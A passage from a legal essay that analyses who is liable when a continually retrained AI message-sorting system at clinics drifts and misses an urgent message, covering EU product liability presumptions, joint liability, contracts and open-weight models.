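Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that another principle, material contribution to damage, applies when several wrongdoers each contributed to a single harm but no one contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. In the toy model, two cleared flags were enough to hide the insulin message. If three clinics shared that model and each carelessly cleared one such flag, each could say that the other two would have hidden the message anyway, and all three would escape liability under the ordinary test. Material contribution prevents this. The real dispute doesn't need the principle, because the staff's habit and the company's retraining were both necessary for the copy to drift.

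### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The European Union's product liability directive has written rules for the same problem. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, so the company might have to produce a readable history of the clinic's copy instead of the model's raw weights.

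Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

- It presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- It presumes causation if the claimant has established a defect and the harm is the sort that such a defect would typically cause.
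- It presumes a defect, causation or both if proof would be excessively difficult, despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that what is missing is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The recitals give machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof excessively difficult, and add that the claimant need not explain how the AI system works to show this difficulty.

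The last presumption matters most in countries that require strong proof. German law ordinarily requires a judge's full conviction, so without the presumption, a 67% chance based on miss rates might not be enough. It is doubtful that a 44% chance could count as "likely", since the directive doesn't define the word and its drafters wanted to avoid reversing the burden of proof.

A company that had already deleted the June copy might face no presumption for failing to disclose it, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The recitals partly fill this gap by treating a product as non-compliant if it lacks the means of logging that the law requires. But the AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems will not yet apply in October 2027, so a patient harmed then might have to rely on the presumption for excessive difficulty.

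If the court presumes that the drift caused the injury, a company that keeps its earlier versions can defend itself by replaying the message and showing that the January version missed it too.

### The insurance agent

Once the cause is known, the court has to decide who pays. This is hard when a system learns in use, as in Wilf-Townsend's case of an insurance agent whose ordinary work teaches a model to discriminate.

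The example doesn't specify how this happens, but it could be innocent. Suppose the agent, without considering anyone's race, often raises the suggested price for customers in a few districts after a run of expensive claims. The model learns to charge more there, and most people in those districts belong to one ethnic group.

Wilf-Townsend argues that developers are an obvious target for regulation of today's models because they have the most expertise and also create the models' abilities and safeguards. When a model learns in use, some of that control moves to people who know much less and can't run tests. The developer may not even have access to the agent's copy.

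Wilf-Townsend raises the possibility of making the software company liable, since it adapted the model for insurers, but leaves the question open. The software company seems the best choice in this example. It knows the insurance trade, it chose to let the model learn from agents' decisions, and it could regularly test each copy with pairs of applications that differ only in the customer's district. The answer would change if the developer hosted every copy and ran the learning itself, or if the agent had set out to make the model discriminate. Wilf-Townsend thinks a user who deliberately makes a model do something illegal should bear some liability, but notes that such users may be hard to detect or unable to pay.

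### Control, knowledge and ability to pay

The same comparison works for the message system.

| Party | Control over the change | Knowledge | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model developer | Little, once the company has its own copies | Knows the model well and the clinics hardly at all | Usually high |
| Message company | High, because it designed the retraining and can stop it | Knows the method and can see every clinic's corrections | Depends on its size and insurance |
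| Clinic | Some, through how its staff use the system | Knows its patients and habits, but can't see other clinics' figures | Moderate, usually with insurance |
| Member of staff | Each click has a small effect | May not know that clicks train the system | Low |

A court shouldn't hold the foundation model developer liable merely because it is rich, since being able to pay doesn't make it careless. Ability to pay matters more to legislators, who may want to place liability on a party that can insure against it.

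Control and knowledge depend partly on design. Fernández Llorca and colleagues imagine a school robot that adapts to the children it meets and injures one of them. The possible defendants they list are the robot's maker, the suppliers of its AI modules, the provider of the teaching material, the company running the service and the school. They think a claim against the school would probably fail, because the robot was meant to work without a teacher's supervision. The UK taskforce similarly thinks that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own (Pinsent Masons).

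An update can also add defendants. In another of the researchers' examples, a cleaning robot hits a pushchair. The maker might have released a faulty update, a supplier might have failed to send out a repair, or the operator might have failed to install one. The accident would look the same in each case, so who pays may depend on the update history.

### Joint liability and contracts

A patient doesn't usually have to work out each party's share. In English law, if two parties' carelessness causes a single injury, the patient can recover the full amount from either. The one that pays can then claim a contribution from the other under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Suppose the injury costs $500,000 and a court assigns 70% to the company and 30% to the clinic. If the company is bankrupt, the clinic pays the whole $500,000. Many American states have limited this rule, and in some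 the patient would receive only the clinic's $150,000.

The patient may not need to sue the company. The taskforce's final statement says that an NHS trust, which runs public hospitals, can't escape liability for a faulty diagnostic tool by blaming the developer. Its duty to treat patients safely is "non-delegable", meaning that it remains responsible even if somebody else does the work. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* notes that the trust can then seek a contribution from the developer. If the same duty applies to the clinic, the patient can sue the clinic, which is easy to identify, and the clinic can use its contract and logs to pursue the company. The patient would probably still have to show that somebody had been careless.

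The clinic and the company can agree by contract how to divide a loss between themselves, but the contract can't reduce what the patient is owed. English law doesn't let a business use a contract or notice to exclude liability for negligently causing personal injury, and Article 15 of the directive prevents contracts from limiting an injured person's claim. If the contract caps the company's contribution at $200,000, a clinic that has paid the patient $500,000 bears $300,000, even though the court thought it only 30% responsible.

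A&O Shearman calls application developers the "squeezed middle". The message company may have to accept liability to get clinics to buy its system, while the much larger supplier of its foundation model accepts almost none. Under the directive, a manufacturer that uses a very small company's software as a component can agree not to recover from that company any compensation it pays. This doesn't protect a small company that depends on a large supplier.

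Contributory negligence reduces compensation when the injured person was also at fault. The taskforce's example is somebody who follows an AI's driving route despite knowing that it is dangerous and that there is a safer one. Mills & Reeve report that people using AI outside business are less likely to be at fault in this way. The patient whose message went unmarked was almost certainly not at fault, because they couldn't have known that a copy of the software had drifted. Under Article 13 of the directive, the company also can't reduce the patient's compensation on the ground that a third party, such as the clinic, contributed to the harm.

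### Modified products and openly released weights

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. The modifier can escape liability by proving that the harm came from a part of the product the modification didn't affect. If a clinic fine-tuned its copy of the system to give doses and passed it to other clinics, it would probably be liable for wrong doses but not for an earlier fault in how the system marks messages.

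The staff who cleared the flags didn't modify the product in this sense, because the company designed and ran the retraining. The foundation model's developer also has a good defence, because the maker of a component isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product, and the message company decided that the system would learn from cleared flags.

The gap between expertise and control is widest when a developer releases a model's weights openly, because the developer can neither see nor undo later changes. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the message company built its product on such a model, the company, not the model's developer, would be liable for the model's defects.

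The exemption may not cover a business that gives its weights away to attract customers for other services, since the release could be part of a commercial activity. The developer could still argue that later changes were outside its control. According to the recitals, merely making it technically possible to connect other components, or failing to prohibit them, isn't consent. But an open licence expressly permits people to modify the model, and a court might treat that as consent to the modification. The better view is that general permission to change a model is too remote from any particular change to make the developer responsible for it. The developer should still be liable for defects that were in the weights when it released them.

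### The staff who cleared the flags

The member of staff who tidied the screen is unlikely to pay anything. If clearing the flags was careless, the clinic would normally be liable as their employer. Whether it was careless depends largely on what the company had told the clinic.

If nobody told the staff that clearing a flag trains the system, they had no reason to think that tidying a screen could affect a patient four months later, and the company should bear nearly all the loss. If the company gave a clear warning and managers ignored it, the clinic's share should rise, perhaps to a quarter. It should not rise much further if clearing flags was the only way to tidy the screen, because the company could have provided a second button that removed a flag without training the system.

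The clinic also helped to prolong the danger if its staff found urgent messages unmarked in June and said nothing until 1 August. But the October injury came two months after the complaint. By then the company had the corrections, the earlier versions and a specific warning, so it would still bear most of the responsibility for that injury.

Responsibility for the wrong dose should be divided differently. The patient doesn't have to show that retraining changed the answer, because the complaint is that the company should have blocked dose questions, which would have stopped any version from answering. The company might argue that the staff member would have asked another chatbot instead, but it would need evidence. The clinic bears more of the blame here, because someone treated a patient using a figure from a message sorter without checking it in a reference book. But the company had known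 about the practice for a month and let it continue at 50 clinics. An equal split would be defensible, though a clear prohibition in the contract would shift somewhat more responsibility to the clinic.
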